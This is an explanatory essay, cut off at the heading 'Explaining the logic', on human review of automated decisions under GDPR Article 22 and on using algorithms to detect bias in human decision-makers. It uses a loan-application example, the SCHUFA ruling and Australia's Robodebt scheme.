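# Human review of automated decisions, and the use of algorithms to expose bias in human experts

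## What is a solely automated decision, and what is implicit bias?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a welfare payment or a job interview. The software may apply fixed rules, or it may be a statistical model built from past cases. Mistakes can leave people without a home or a livelihood, so many legal systems require a human somewhere in the process. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. Its opening words, as quoted in the case note *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen*, give people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing.

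A separate proposal is to use algorithms to check human decisions. Judges, doctors, loan officers and recruiters make biased decisions too, sometimes without knowing it, and some economists and computer scientists think a statistical model can expose bias that questioning the person cannot. Both proposals use words with several meanings, especially "bias". A single loan application is enough to distinguish most of these meanings.

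### From application to decision

An imaginary woman asks an online bank for a loan of €8,000. She enters her income, rent and job, and the bank adds her repayment history. A model uses these data to calculate a score, in this case a 12% probability that she will fail to repay. This is above the bank's threshold of 10%, so the software recommends refusing the loan. Either a person or the software then turns that recommendation into a decision, which she receives by email.

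The bank bases the score on records of earlier borrowers, which show what it knew about each of them on the day they applied and whether they repaid. It has no repayment record for the people it turned away. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) distinguish two programs that people tend to confuse. The "trainer" works through the old records and finds the rule that best predicts a chosen outcome. That rule is the "screener", which takes a new application and returns a number. The screener has no discretion, but the bank's staff did when they chose the old cases, the facts the model may use and the outcome it should predict. For example, a model that predicts whether a borrower will miss a payment within a year can rank the same applicants differently from one that predicts whether the loan will cost the bank money.

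*Testing discrimination in practice*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that so-called automated systems rarely run without human judgement, and that a real decision is usually a series of smaller ones. Almost any system would therefore pass a test that asked only whether a human was involved. The bank's loan model would pass, since someone at the bank chose the 10%. The draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does not count designing a system as meaningful involvement, because designers finish their work long before anyone decides about a particular applicant. The ICO does accept that some automation only carries out a human decision. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it takes, and software accepts or rejects cards accordingly, the business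 made the decision. The loan model goes further because it evaluates the applicant.

### Where a person can stand

The bank could require a loan officer to act on the recommendation before the email is sent, which would make her a *human in the loop*. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), using a taxonomy from Baum and Laux, describes this role as constitutive, meaning that there is no output without the person. In a lending scenario in *AI and Human Oversight* (2025), the officer has the final say and weighs exceptional circumstances, such as a recent change of job. Suppose the applicant started a better-paid job last month and the model has only last year's income. If the officer approves the loan against the recommendation, her decision is an *override*.

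The software could also send the emails itself while someone monitors the traffic and can stop or change a decision. This person is *on the loop*, and Baum and Laux call her role corrective because the process runs without her unless she steps in. A person considers an applicant's case only if something about it stands out. A manager might be further removed, setting the targets and looking at monthly totals. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places that manager "over the loop" and lists the drawbacks of each arrangement. Having a person approve every case gives the strongest control, but it is slow, and under heavy volume it becomes rubber-stamping. Monitoring depends on vigilance, which fades over time. A manager who reads totals learns late about harm to any one person.

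Another form of human review happens only when someone complains. In the ICO's example, a bank's system decides in real time whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit, and nobody looks at the case unless the customer challenges the result. The ICO classes this as a decision without meaningful human involvement. Yet the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a similar safeguard. According to the European Parliament's summary, a consumer can obtain human intervention whenever a creditworthiness check involves automated processing. Member states must apply the directive's rules from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). The weakness of this safeguard is that applicants have to suspect that software played a part and then ask for a review. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, notes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that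 people do not always know they are subject to automated decisions.

A *solely automated decision* is a decision about a person made without meaningful human involvement. Involvement is meaningful when a reviewer considers the case and has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome, though statutes and courts determine the exact legal test. In *decision support*, a model gives a score or recommendation to a person, who then decides. For example, *CredWise* (2026), a credit-risk tool, gives a reviewer the prediction, the relevant lending policy and an explanation, and the reviewer makes the lending decision.

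Decision support and full automation are clearly distinct on paper, but in practice the difference depends on what the officer does with the package. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. An officer who accepts recommendations mainly because a computer made them adds nothing to the process. The EDPS regards such a process as effectively equivalent to an automated one, and cites the term "quasi-automation" for it. The same system and job could therefore amount to decision support on a day with ten files and to something close to full automation on a day with two hundred.

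### Disparity, discrimination and their causes

Now suppose the bank approves 70% of applicants from group A and 55% of applicants from group B. That 15-point gap is a *disparity*, meaning a difference in outcomes between groups, whatever its cause. The bank may be treating group B unfairly, or applicants from group B may have lower incomes for reasons that have nothing to do with the bank, though those reasons may also be unjust.

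*Direct discrimination* means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity or sex. An officer who demands a guarantor from group B applicants, but not from group A applicants with identical files, discriminates directly. *Indirect discrimination* works through a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a disadvantage without good justification. Suppose the bank refuses everyone who has lived at the same address for less than five years. If this excludes a far larger share of group B than of group A, and time at an address predicts almost nothing about repayment, the rule discriminates indirectly even if nobody at the bank intended it to.

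American lawyers use the rough counterparts "disparate treatment" and "disparate impact". Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a power company had made a high school diploma a condition of promotion. The requirement drastically cut the number of Black employees who qualified, and the US Supreme Court found that it had little to do with job performance. In *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026) estimate disparate impact by comparing people who carry the same risk and treating the gap that remains between groups as unjustified. They point out that the distinction matters greatly for software because lending models rarely receive race as an input. These models therefore seldom treat applicants differently by race in the legally relevant sense, but they can still produce an unjustified gap.

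The officer could be treating group B worse for several reasons. One is *prejudice*, which economists following Gary Becker call taste-based discrimination. A prejudiced officer approves group A applicants with up to a 10% risk of default but wants group B applicants below 6%, so he turns away customers who would have been profitable for the bank. Another is *statistical discrimination*, which can happen without any dislike. The officer cannot tell how reliable an applicant is, so he relies on what he believes about the average default rate in her group, and a reliable applicant from group B is treated worse because of other people's defaults. Kleinberg and colleagues note that American law generally forbids this as well, even where the average is accurate and using it would be profitable.

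*Implicit bias* is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Implicit Bias* (2015) starts from research suggesting that people can act on prejudice and stereotypes without intending to. Its example is Frank, who believes that women and men are equally suited to careers but may still distrust feedback from his female colleagues. At the bank, an officer like Frank would believe in equal treatment but still read six months without work as a warning sign in a group B file and as a sabbatical in a group A file.

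Definitions of implicit bias differ on whether Frank knows that he does this. The philosopher Jennifer Saul, quoted in *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Bias*, defines the biases as unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes findings that challenge the idea that people cannot report their implicit biases, and it identifies at least four things that researchers mean by "implicit". A neutral definition is a group-based influence on judgement that the person does not intend or may not be aware of. This is loose, and *The Heterogeneity of Implicit Bias* argues that broad characterisations have produced misleading generalisations and sometimes counterproductive advice. But a tighter definition would assume something about the officer's mind that is still in dispute.

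Unintended bias can also affect the records that a model later learns from. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Word, Zanna and Cooper, in which white students at Princeton interviewed Black and white applicants who were all working for the experimenters. The students sat closer to the white applicants and gave them more time. The researchers then had trained interviewers treat students in one of the two styles, chosen at random. Observers rated the answers of students who got the colder, shorter interview as worse. Similarly, a loan officer who hurries through meetings with group B applicants may end up with thinner files on them, which will make those applicants look weaker to anyone who later reads the files or trains a model on them.

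### Bias and noise

So far "bias" has meant a tendency to disfavour a group. Statisticians use the word more broadly, for error that tends in one direction, and contrast it with *noise*, which is scatter in the errors. In an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman defined bias as the average error in judgements, and his co-author Olivier Sibony defined noise as unwanted variability in professional judgements.

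Imagine an applicant whose true risk of default is 8%, and five officers who each estimate it. At one branch they put it at 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14%. Their average is exactly right, so the branch has no bias, but with a threshold of 10% three of them approve the loan and two refuse it. At another branch the estimates are 12, 13, 13, 13 and 14%. These officers hardly disagree, and all five wrongly refuse. A standard identity combines the two kinds of error:

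mean squared error = bias² + noise²

where noise is the standard deviation of the estimates. At the scattered branch the sum is 0 + 18 = 18, and at the harsh branch it is 25 + 0.4 = 25.4. The harsh branch is further from the truth overall, though a visitor would probably find it the better run of the two.

The second branch discriminates if its error differs between groups, for example if it overstates risk by five points for group B and not at all for group A. If it overstates everybody's risk by five points, it is harsh and loses business, but it treats both groups alike.

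Noise shows up only in the statistics of many judgements, Kahneman explains in Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, and he recommends a "noise audit" wherever several people do an interchangeable job. In Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), he says that such an audit found differences of 50% between insurance underwriters, where people typically expect about 10% in a well-run firm. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) gives patents as another example, since whether a patent is granted depends significantly on which examiner happens to get the application. In Kahneman's opinion, bias has received too much attention relative to noise, though he concedes that it is hard to say which is more common.

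Bias and noise can also mix. *Testing discrimination in practice* describes a study of juvenile courts in Louisiana, where judges imposed sentences about 7% longer in the week after Louisiana State University's football team lost a game it was expected to win. The whole effect came from judges who had earned their undergraduate degrees there. The effect is noise because a football result has nothing to do with the cases, but the extra time fell more heavily on Black defendants.

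A fixed scoring model gives the same file the same score every time, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* lists this kind of consistency among the benefits of automation. The guidance also warns that algorithmic systems may reproduce or amplify past inequalities in their training data, and that errors scale quickly. A model can remove the variation between officers' decisions while keeping a bias that all the officers shared.

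### Who checks whom

We can now state two claims about the loan. The first is that a human should check the machine's decision. The model uses only the data it has, but an officer can notice the new job, or the typing error that turned a rent of €900 into €9,000. The EDPS describes human involvement as a safeguard that people increasingly see as necessary, but adds that a human in the process does not by itself ensure better outcomes.

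The other claim is that a machine can check the human. Kleinberg and colleagues base their argument on how little anyone can learn by questioning people. Even an honest Frank cannot be sure whether he would have approved the same file from group A. With a stored model, researchers can test this by changing the group entry, running the model again and comparing the scores. The argument mostly concerns decisions in which an algorithm already plays a part, and it depends on someone having kept the training data and a record of the design choices. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. To audit purely human decisions, researchers must also train a model on past cases and compare the officers' decisions with its predictions.

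A bank could accept both claims. Its officers could review every recommendation, and once a year its analysts could compare how often each officer overrides the model for group A and for group B. The claims differ on who is likely to be wrong when the officer and the model disagree. If the officer lends to the applicant despite her score of 12%, someone who relies on the officer as the safeguard will think the safeguard worked, while someone who relies on the model as the yardstick will want an explanation, especially if this officer's generous overrides go mostly to group A. Waiting to see whether this applicant repays doesn't help much. Even if the model is exactly right, 88 out of every 100 people with her score will repay, so it takes a great many such loans to show which of the two was mistaken.

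## Why should a person have a right to a human decision?

The legal right to a human decision began in France in the 1970s, long before lenders used machine learning to score loan applications. The fears behind it changed from one law to the next, and not all of them were about mistakes. The other fears matter because formulas often predict better than people do. If the only reason to involve a loan officer is that she is more accurate than the software, the right no longer serves a purpose once the software becomes more accurate.

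### From the SAFARI affair to the GDPR

In the early 1970s the French government was quietly building SAFARI, a system for linking official files on citizens through a single identification number. In March 1974 *Le Monde* played on the name in a headline about hunting the French. The government then renamed the register and appointed a commission that worked in the open, as Vitalis recounts in *Informatique et liberté*. The prime minister also barred departments from linking more files without his permission, according to the Commission Informatique et Libertés' *Rapport Tricot* (1975). When a bill followed, critics in the Sénat, the upper house, warned that a computer could combine scattered data into a stereotyped and false image of a person, and that linked files would serve a police state.

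France's law of January 1978 set stricter limits on courts than on public bodies or private firms. Under Article 2, as it appears in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), a court assessing someone's behaviour could not base its decision, even partly, on an automated profile of his personality. Public bodies and private firms could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The justice ministry still cited the rule for courts after 2016, in an answer to the Assemblée nationale.

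Few countries copied the French rule until the EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995. Article 15 required every member state to give people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of "certain personal aspects", such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, finds two fears in the European Commission's drafting papers. In 1990 the Commission worried that powerful institutions would make decisions about a person from her "data shadow" and leave her no way to influence them. By 1992 it also worried that officials might give too much weight to results that looked objective and so abdicate their own responsibility. Bygrave sees a concern for human dignity behind both fears.

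Under the Commission's 1992 commentary, the bank in the earlier example could approve loans by score alone, but after a bad score it should protect the applicant, for instance by withholding its final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case.

The right in Article 15 applied only if four conditions were all met, which is why Bygrave compared it to a house of cards. There had to be a decision, it had to have legal or other significant effects, it had to be based solely on automated processing, and the data had to be used to evaluate the person's character in some way. An automated assessment of someone's payment history meets the last condition, but a cash machine not paying out because the account is empty does not. The research network FIDIS looked for case law on Article 15 and found none.

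Article 22 of the GDPR replaced Article 15 in 2018. In the same year the Council of Europe, whose membership extends well beyond the EU, adopted a modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+. Under its version, which emphasises being heard, nobody should be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into consideration.

### Correcting mistakes

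The most familiar argument for the right is practical.

- Premise 1: An automated system will sometimes be wrong about a person because it lacks a fact or has a false one.
- Premise 2: Someone who looks at the case can find the mistake and put it right.
- Conclusion: The person should be able to have someone look.

*A Right to a Human Decision*, a critique of the right by the legal scholar Aziz Huq, opens with a case that supports it. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. She got the error corrected only because one conscientious employee checked.

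Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a national scale. Welfare benefits depended on a person's income each fortnight, and the government wanted to recover overpayments. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the system took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the fortnightly income she had reported. If the figures differed, it automatically raised a debt.

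Imagine a student who works for 13 fortnights at A$1,600 each, then studies for the other 13, earns nothing and claims a benefit. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She truthfully reports no income while studying and receives the full A$500. Her income for the year is A$20,800, so the system calculates:

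average income = 20,800 ÷ 26 = A$800 a fortnight

benefit due at that income = 500 − 0.5 × (800 − 100) = A$150

supposed debt = 13 × (500 − 150) = A$4,550

She owes nothing. The tax record and the division are correct, but income averaging works only for people who earn the same amount all year. Peter Whiteford, who examined averaging for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumption fits students especially badly, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

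About 526,000 people received debt notices under the Robodebt scheme, Information Age reports. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quotes the inquiry's description of the scheme as "neither fair nor legal".

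An officer with the student's payslips could have spotted the error in minutes, but an officer told to divide by 26 would have reached the same A$4,550. Robodebt is therefore good evidence for a check by someone who has other information and the authority to use it, and weaker evidence for human involvement alone. It is also fairly good evidence for changing the rule instead of adding human review, since abandoning averaging would have spared everyone at once, including people who never complained.

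That remedy is close to the one Huq (2020) prefers. He argues that people should have "a right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one made by a tool that does not rely on flawed training data, meets common standards of industry performance and respects due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense of the term, in which a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that 12 of every 100 applicants given a 12% chance of default do default. Huq offers the idea tentatively and leaves most of the detail for later work.

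His case against individual human review draws on research that goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Meehl collected studies that compared clinicians with simple statistical rules in predicting outcomes such as success in training or response to treatment. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them. A meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons by William Grove and colleagues in 2000 found the mechanical method about 10% more accurate on average. Many comparisons were near ties, and clinicians were clearly ahead in only a few.

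These studies mostly compare a person with a formula, whereas a reviewer sees the formula's answer and can change it. Even if she is less accurate than the formula overall, she could improve the results if she is usually right when she departs from it. Evidence on overrides is therefore more relevant, but it is not encouraging either. Huq cites two studies of probation officers who adjusted risk scores, and in both the adjustments made predictions less accurate. He also cites US federal sentencing, where differences between judges rose sharply after the Supreme Court freed them from binding guidelines in 2005. The sentencing example is weaker because a sentence has no true value against which to count errors, and Huq concedes that a disparity alone does not prove a flaw.

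Limiting review to people who appeal doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people without a good case will appeal too. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. Half of those 100 appeal, and so do a fifth of the other 900, which gives the reviewer 50 good appeals and 180 bad ones. If she decides 80% of each kind correctly, she reverses 40 wrong refusals and 36 correct ones. At 70%, she reverses 35 wrong refusals and 54 correct ones, so the system makes more mistakes than it would without her.

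The count gives both mistakes equal weight. If losing a home is at least twice as harmful as giving housing aid to someone who doesn't qualify, even the 70% reviewer is worth having. Huq's warning that wrongful reversals also have victims is fair, particularly in bail cases, but how to weigh one victim against another is not a question about accuracy. The argument from correcting mistakes depends on human accuracy only in the cases where the reviewer changes the outcome.

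### The individual case

A person might accept that the bank's model is right about most people and still object that nobody considered her.

- Premise 1: Any general rule fits some people badly, through no fault of theirs.
- Premise 2: Justice requires someone to judge each case on its own merits.
- Premise 3: A model can only apply what it has generalised from other cases.
- Conclusion: A person must do the judging.

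*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) defends the first premise. Different data-driven rules misjudge different people, and the decision-maker usually cannot know in advance who they are. If she could, she would correct the rule for them. In Meehl's famous example of the same problem, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but any sensible person would abandon that prediction on learning that he has just broken his leg.

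Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the ideal in the second premise individual justice, meaning that each case should be assessed without comparing it to earlier ones or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this ideal. More data would not meet the objection. If the bank's model adds the applicant's new job to its inputs, it still judges her by a group, though a smaller one made up of earlier borrowers who had also just changed jobs. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes the related argument that courts' use of predictions drawn from whole populations is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

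Huq replies that people generalise too. The officer who thinks the new job makes repayment more likely is relying on what she knows about jobs and borrowers, and a designer can give a model individual facts as well. He sees no objection to using population-wide evidence for predictions, since we accept it for seat-belt laws and vaccination programmes. His reply seems right about most of a loan officer's work, but it is less convincing in the broken-leg case, where someone has to recognise that a fact nobody planned for is relevant. People also see exceptions where there are none, though, which may be part of why the probation officers' adjustments went wrong.

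Huq accepts a narrower point about blame. If the state penalises someone because most people like her have cheated, the penalty does not depend on whether she cheated, so it gives her no reason to be honest. Robodebt had this defect, because our truthful student would receive the same notice as someone who earned A$800 every fortnight and hid it.

Binns treats individual justice as a separate dimension of justice, alongside consistency and non-discrimination, so the case for it can hold even if humans are found to be less accurate than algorithms. But it must also be weighed against those other dimensions. Binns recognises that uneven use of human judgement can create inequities, for instance if one applicant gets an officer who looks for exceptions and another gets one who doesn't.

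For some decisions, "more accurate" also has little meaning. Meehl's comparisons needed an outcome to predict, such as whether a patient recovered, and there is no such outcome for how much leniency a first offence deserves. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and might never be, though they add that humans often review algorithmic output badly. Huq would also keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component. He and the defenders of human judgement disagree less about sentencing than about routine predictions, the area governments most want to automate.

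### Being heard

The 1990 drafting papers and Convention 108+ both rest on participation.

- Premise 1: Someone who faces a serious loss should be able to put her side to whoever can prevent it.
- Premise 2: A fully automated process takes in only the facts its designers chose.
- Conclusion: She needs access to a person.

One reason to hear the person affected by a decision is that she may know something that would help correct a mistake. Another is that being heard matters even if she loses. Huq mentions research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler in which people who felt officials had treated them fairly were more willing to obey the law afterwards, though Huq notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence.

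Huq doubts that an interest in taking part can support a legal right by itself. Even defendants who represent themselves must follow formal procedures that they may barely understand, and there is no large movement to simplify those procedures for them. Huq suspects that people want a human listener partly out of habit, and that our children may find it normal not to have one. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* likewise suggests that the public may one day call for decisions by AI.

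The preference for a human decision may fade, but it can still deserve respect while people have it. The harder problem is practical, because a hearing is only a courtesy if nothing the applicant says can change the result. Bygrave reads the directive as requiring the people responsible to receive her view and take it into account, presumably before they make a final decision. But a view that can change the result can also make it worse. Although people have an interest in being heard however accurate human decisions are, honouring it does more harm when those decisions are less accurate.

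### Dignity

Bygrave suggests that under Article 15 the insult of being judged by a machine could sometimes count as a significant effect, even without financial loss.

- Premise 1: Institutions must not treat people as mere objects.
- Premise 2: Deciding someone's fate from a data profile alone treats her as an object.
- Conclusion: Institutions must not decide in that way.

The first premise comes from Kant's philosophy and has some legal force. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court relied on human dignity when it overturned a law allowing the state to shoot down hijacked aircraft. Most of the disagreement is about the second premise. Huq points out that a hurried caseworker can humiliate people too, and that someone claiming welfare may prefer a form on a screen to a powerful stranger who discusses her failings. He supports this with suggestive examples but no measurements, citing users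 who find a therapy chatbot easier to talk to because they don't feel judged.

If people differ on whether they want a human to decide, an optional right has an advantage over a general ban on automated decisions, because anyone who would rather not meet a caseworker can leave the right unused. Article 15 allowed either approach. Norway gave people a right to object, while Belgium prohibited the automated decisions. The dignity argument can hold even if humans are no more accurate, but only if the person experiences the human decision as more respectful. A decision by an officer who clears two hundred files a day may not feel that way.

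### Someone who can answer for the outcome

The Commission's 1992 worry about officials who abdicate their responsibilities leads to another argument that does not rest on accuracy.

- Premise 1: Whoever imposes a serious loss on someone should have to give reasons and take responsibility.
- Premise 2: Software cannot take responsibility.
- Conclusion: A person must make the decision.

The conclusion is stronger than the premises support. They require a responsible person, but that could be the manager who adopted the system rather than an officer who decides each case. Huq similarly argues that automated decisions do have human reasons behind them, which designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. He adds that the state often acts without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

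Robodebt shows the problem with leaving responsibility to the people at the top. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking and insurance regulator, records that the scheme was heavily criticised in public by the end of 2016, yet the government continued it until November 2019. The scheme had plenty of people in charge, but an officer who had to defend each debt in person would at least have had to tell the student where the A$800 came from.

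Article 12 of the directive offered a middle course by giving people a right to know the logic behind an automated decision. Bygrave infers that organisations therefore had to understand their own systems and keep usable records of how they worked. A bank could meet these requirements without having an officer decide every application, as long as someone there could explain to the applicant why she was refused the €8,000.

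## When does European law forbid a decision without a human?

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may not make an important decision about someone by automated means alone unless the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even in those cases, the person can normally ask for a human to review the decision afterwards. The bank in the earlier example might therefore lawfully refuse the €8,000 loan before any officer had seen the application, provided an officer looked at it when the applicant complained. How often a bank can do this depends on how strictly courts read a few words of the article, some of which EU lawmakers are now arguing about.

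### Three conditions

The ban applies only if three conditions are met, as the Court of Justice of the EU explained in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The organisation must have made a decision, that decision must rest "solely" on automated processing, and the outcome must have legal effects for the person or affect her "similarly significantly". The old directive also required the processing to evaluate the person's character in some way. The GDPR article includes profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's finances, health or reliability, as only one kind of processing.

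The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court read the word broadly, relying partly on recital 71 in the GDPR's preamble. Recitals are not binding, but judges use them to interpret the articles. Under recital 71, a decision "may include a measure". Its examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention.

The word "solely" in Article 22 causes most of the difficulty. Read literally, it would let an organisation avoid the article by having a clerk approve each automated decision without reviewing it. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU data protection authorities, rejected that reading in its 2017 guidelines. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the guidelines require meaningful human involvement, "not a token review".

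A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or contracts, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a social benefit. A loan refusal is less clear, because the applicant had no right to the €8,000 and the email did not change her legal rights. But Article 22 also covers decisions that affect someone "similarly significantly", and the Court found that a credit score that usually determines the lender's decision does so "at the very least". Most online advertising falls below this level, as Rijo notes. An automatic loan approval also fits the wording of Article 22, because it leads to a contract.

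### When the score is the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will meet their payment commitments and sends the score to lenders and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong.

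SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method. It would not disclose which factors it used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she took the authority to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

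SCHUFA takes the natural position that calculating a score only prepares for a decision, which the bank makes later. A score of 12% isn't a refusal, and another bank might accept the same applicant.

The Court of Justice of the EU disagreed and found that all three conditions were met. The word "decision" was broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. The calculation was automated, and nobody disputed that it was profiling. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score played a "determining role", so producing it was itself a decision under Article 22.

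The Court's other argument was that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not effectively exercise her GDPR right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. SCHUFA could refuse her request because it had made no decision, and the bank, which may well owe her an explanation, doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score. The Court also saw a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work in this way, since the article's requirements would not apply to the calculation that determined the outcome.

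The ruling closes this gap, but awkwardly, because whether SCHUFA has made a decision now depends on how someone else uses its score. The same score is an automated decision if the bank receiving it nearly always follows it, but not if the bank treats it as one factor among many. An agency would need to know how its customers use its scores to know its own obligations. The Court also did not say how strongly a lender must draw on a score. Following it in "almost all cases" is enough, but the judgment does not settle whether 70% of cases would be. Still, the alternative seems worse for applicants, because the people who understand the score would have no duty to explain it.

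### A ban or a right to object?

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions. This could mean that such a decision is lawful unless the person objects, or that organisations must not make such decisions even if no one objects. The old directive left each country to choose between the two.

Like the Working Party, the Court read Article 22 as a prohibition. It held that the article "lays down a prohibition in principle", which a person does not have to invoke. The Court explained this only briefly, but the structure of the article supports its reading. Article 22 makes an exception for explicit consent, an exception that would have little point if people lost their protection simply by failing to object.

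Suppose a bank automatically refuses 1,000 people, no exception applies, and 20 of them object. If Article 22 were only a right to object, the other 980 refusals would stand. Under a prohibition, all 1,000 are unlawful, and a regulator can act without waiting for a complaint. This matters because people often don't know that software made the decision.

### The exceptions, and what people get in return

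The contract exception matters most to businesses. It applies if the decision is "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract" with the person. Under the Working Party's narrow reading, automation is not necessary if the organisation has another effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. Its example of a case that might qualify is an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job and could not realistically find suitable candidates without first using software to sift out the irrelevant ones. A bank with a few dozen loan applications a week would find that harder to argue.

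A national or EU law can also authorise automated decisions, for example to monitor fraud and tax evasion (recital 71). Germany had a provision on credit scoring that might have authorised SCHUFA's scoring, but the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts about it because it regulates how businesses use scores, not how agencies produce them. The Court of Justice of the EU left that question to the German court, but said that any such law must require suitable statistical methods and steps to reduce errors and prevent discrimination. The law must also let people obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result. It must respect the GDPR's general rules too, so a legislature may not decide once and for all that a lender's interests outweigh a borrower's.

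The last exception is explicit consent. The GDPR's general rules also require consent to be freely given, so a ticked box is a weak basis if the bank won't consider anyone who leaves it empty.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least provide human intervention, let the person express her point of view, and let her contest the decision. Article 22 does not require an independent reviewer, so the organisation can use one of its own employees. Under Recital 71, the organisation should also explain the decision and should avoid making such decisions about children, but neither point appears in the article itself.

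These safeguards normally apply after the decision. Under the exceptions, software can decide first and the applicant has to ask for a person to be involved, whereas the ban requires a person's involvement before the decision affects her.

The rules are stricter for sensitive data, which the GDPR calls "special categories" and which include ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. A contract alone does not permit an automated decision based on such data. The person must have explicitly consented to their use, or a law must allow it for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases the organisation needs suitable safeguards. These rules could affect the bank if its model uses the applicant's account history, which will include any payments to a clinic or a church. In 2022 the Court held, in a different case, that information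 which indirectly reveals sensitive facts can also count as sensitive.

### One refusal, three ways

The loan applicant from earlier has a 12% risk of default, above the bank's threshold of 10%. She receives the same refusal email in each of the following versions of her case.

In the first version, the software sends the email within seconds. All three conditions are met, and the case is practically the example in recital 71. The bank needs an exception, and will probably argue that the decision was necessary for a contract. If that argument succeeds, the refusal is lawful, but the bank must let her speak to someone who can consider her new job. If it fails, and there is no consent or authorising law, the refusal is unlawful because the software decided alone, even if she was certain to default.

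In the second version, a clerk opens the file, sees the 12% and clicks "refuse". Last year he handled 1,000 files above the threshold and approved four of them. The legal result depends on who calculated the score. If an outside agency did, the SCHUFA judgment applies almost directly. The agency's score is itself a decision, even though a clerk at the bank handles the file, so the agency needs its own exception to the ban.

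The SCHUFA judgment fits less neatly if the bank calculated the score itself. The Court was worried about a case with three parties, in which the one making the decision relies on a score that only another party can explain. A bank with its own model makes the decision and can also explain the score. The Court's broad definition of a decision might still cover the bank's score, but it is simpler to ask whether the clerk had a real part in the decision. If he didn't, the case is the same as the first version. Four approvals in 1,000 look suspicious, but they don't prove that his part was a formality, because a careful person with a very good model might also agree with it nearly every time. A regulator would have to find out what he did with the files.

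In the third version, an officer studies the application. She sees the new job, asks for a payslip, notices a large debt that the model had already counted, and refuses. Because the score was one of several things she considered, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant has no right under that article to contest the refusal.

An applicant whose file a loan officer read carefully may also have a weaker right to an explanation. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least" for automated decisions of the kind in Article 22, so people refused by a machine have the clearest entitlement. The applicant can still ask for a copy of her data, but she may learn less about why the bank refused her. For consumer loans, the new Consumer Credit Directive partly makes up for this, because its right to human intervention does not depend on whether a person or a machine made the final decision.

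### Explaining the logic

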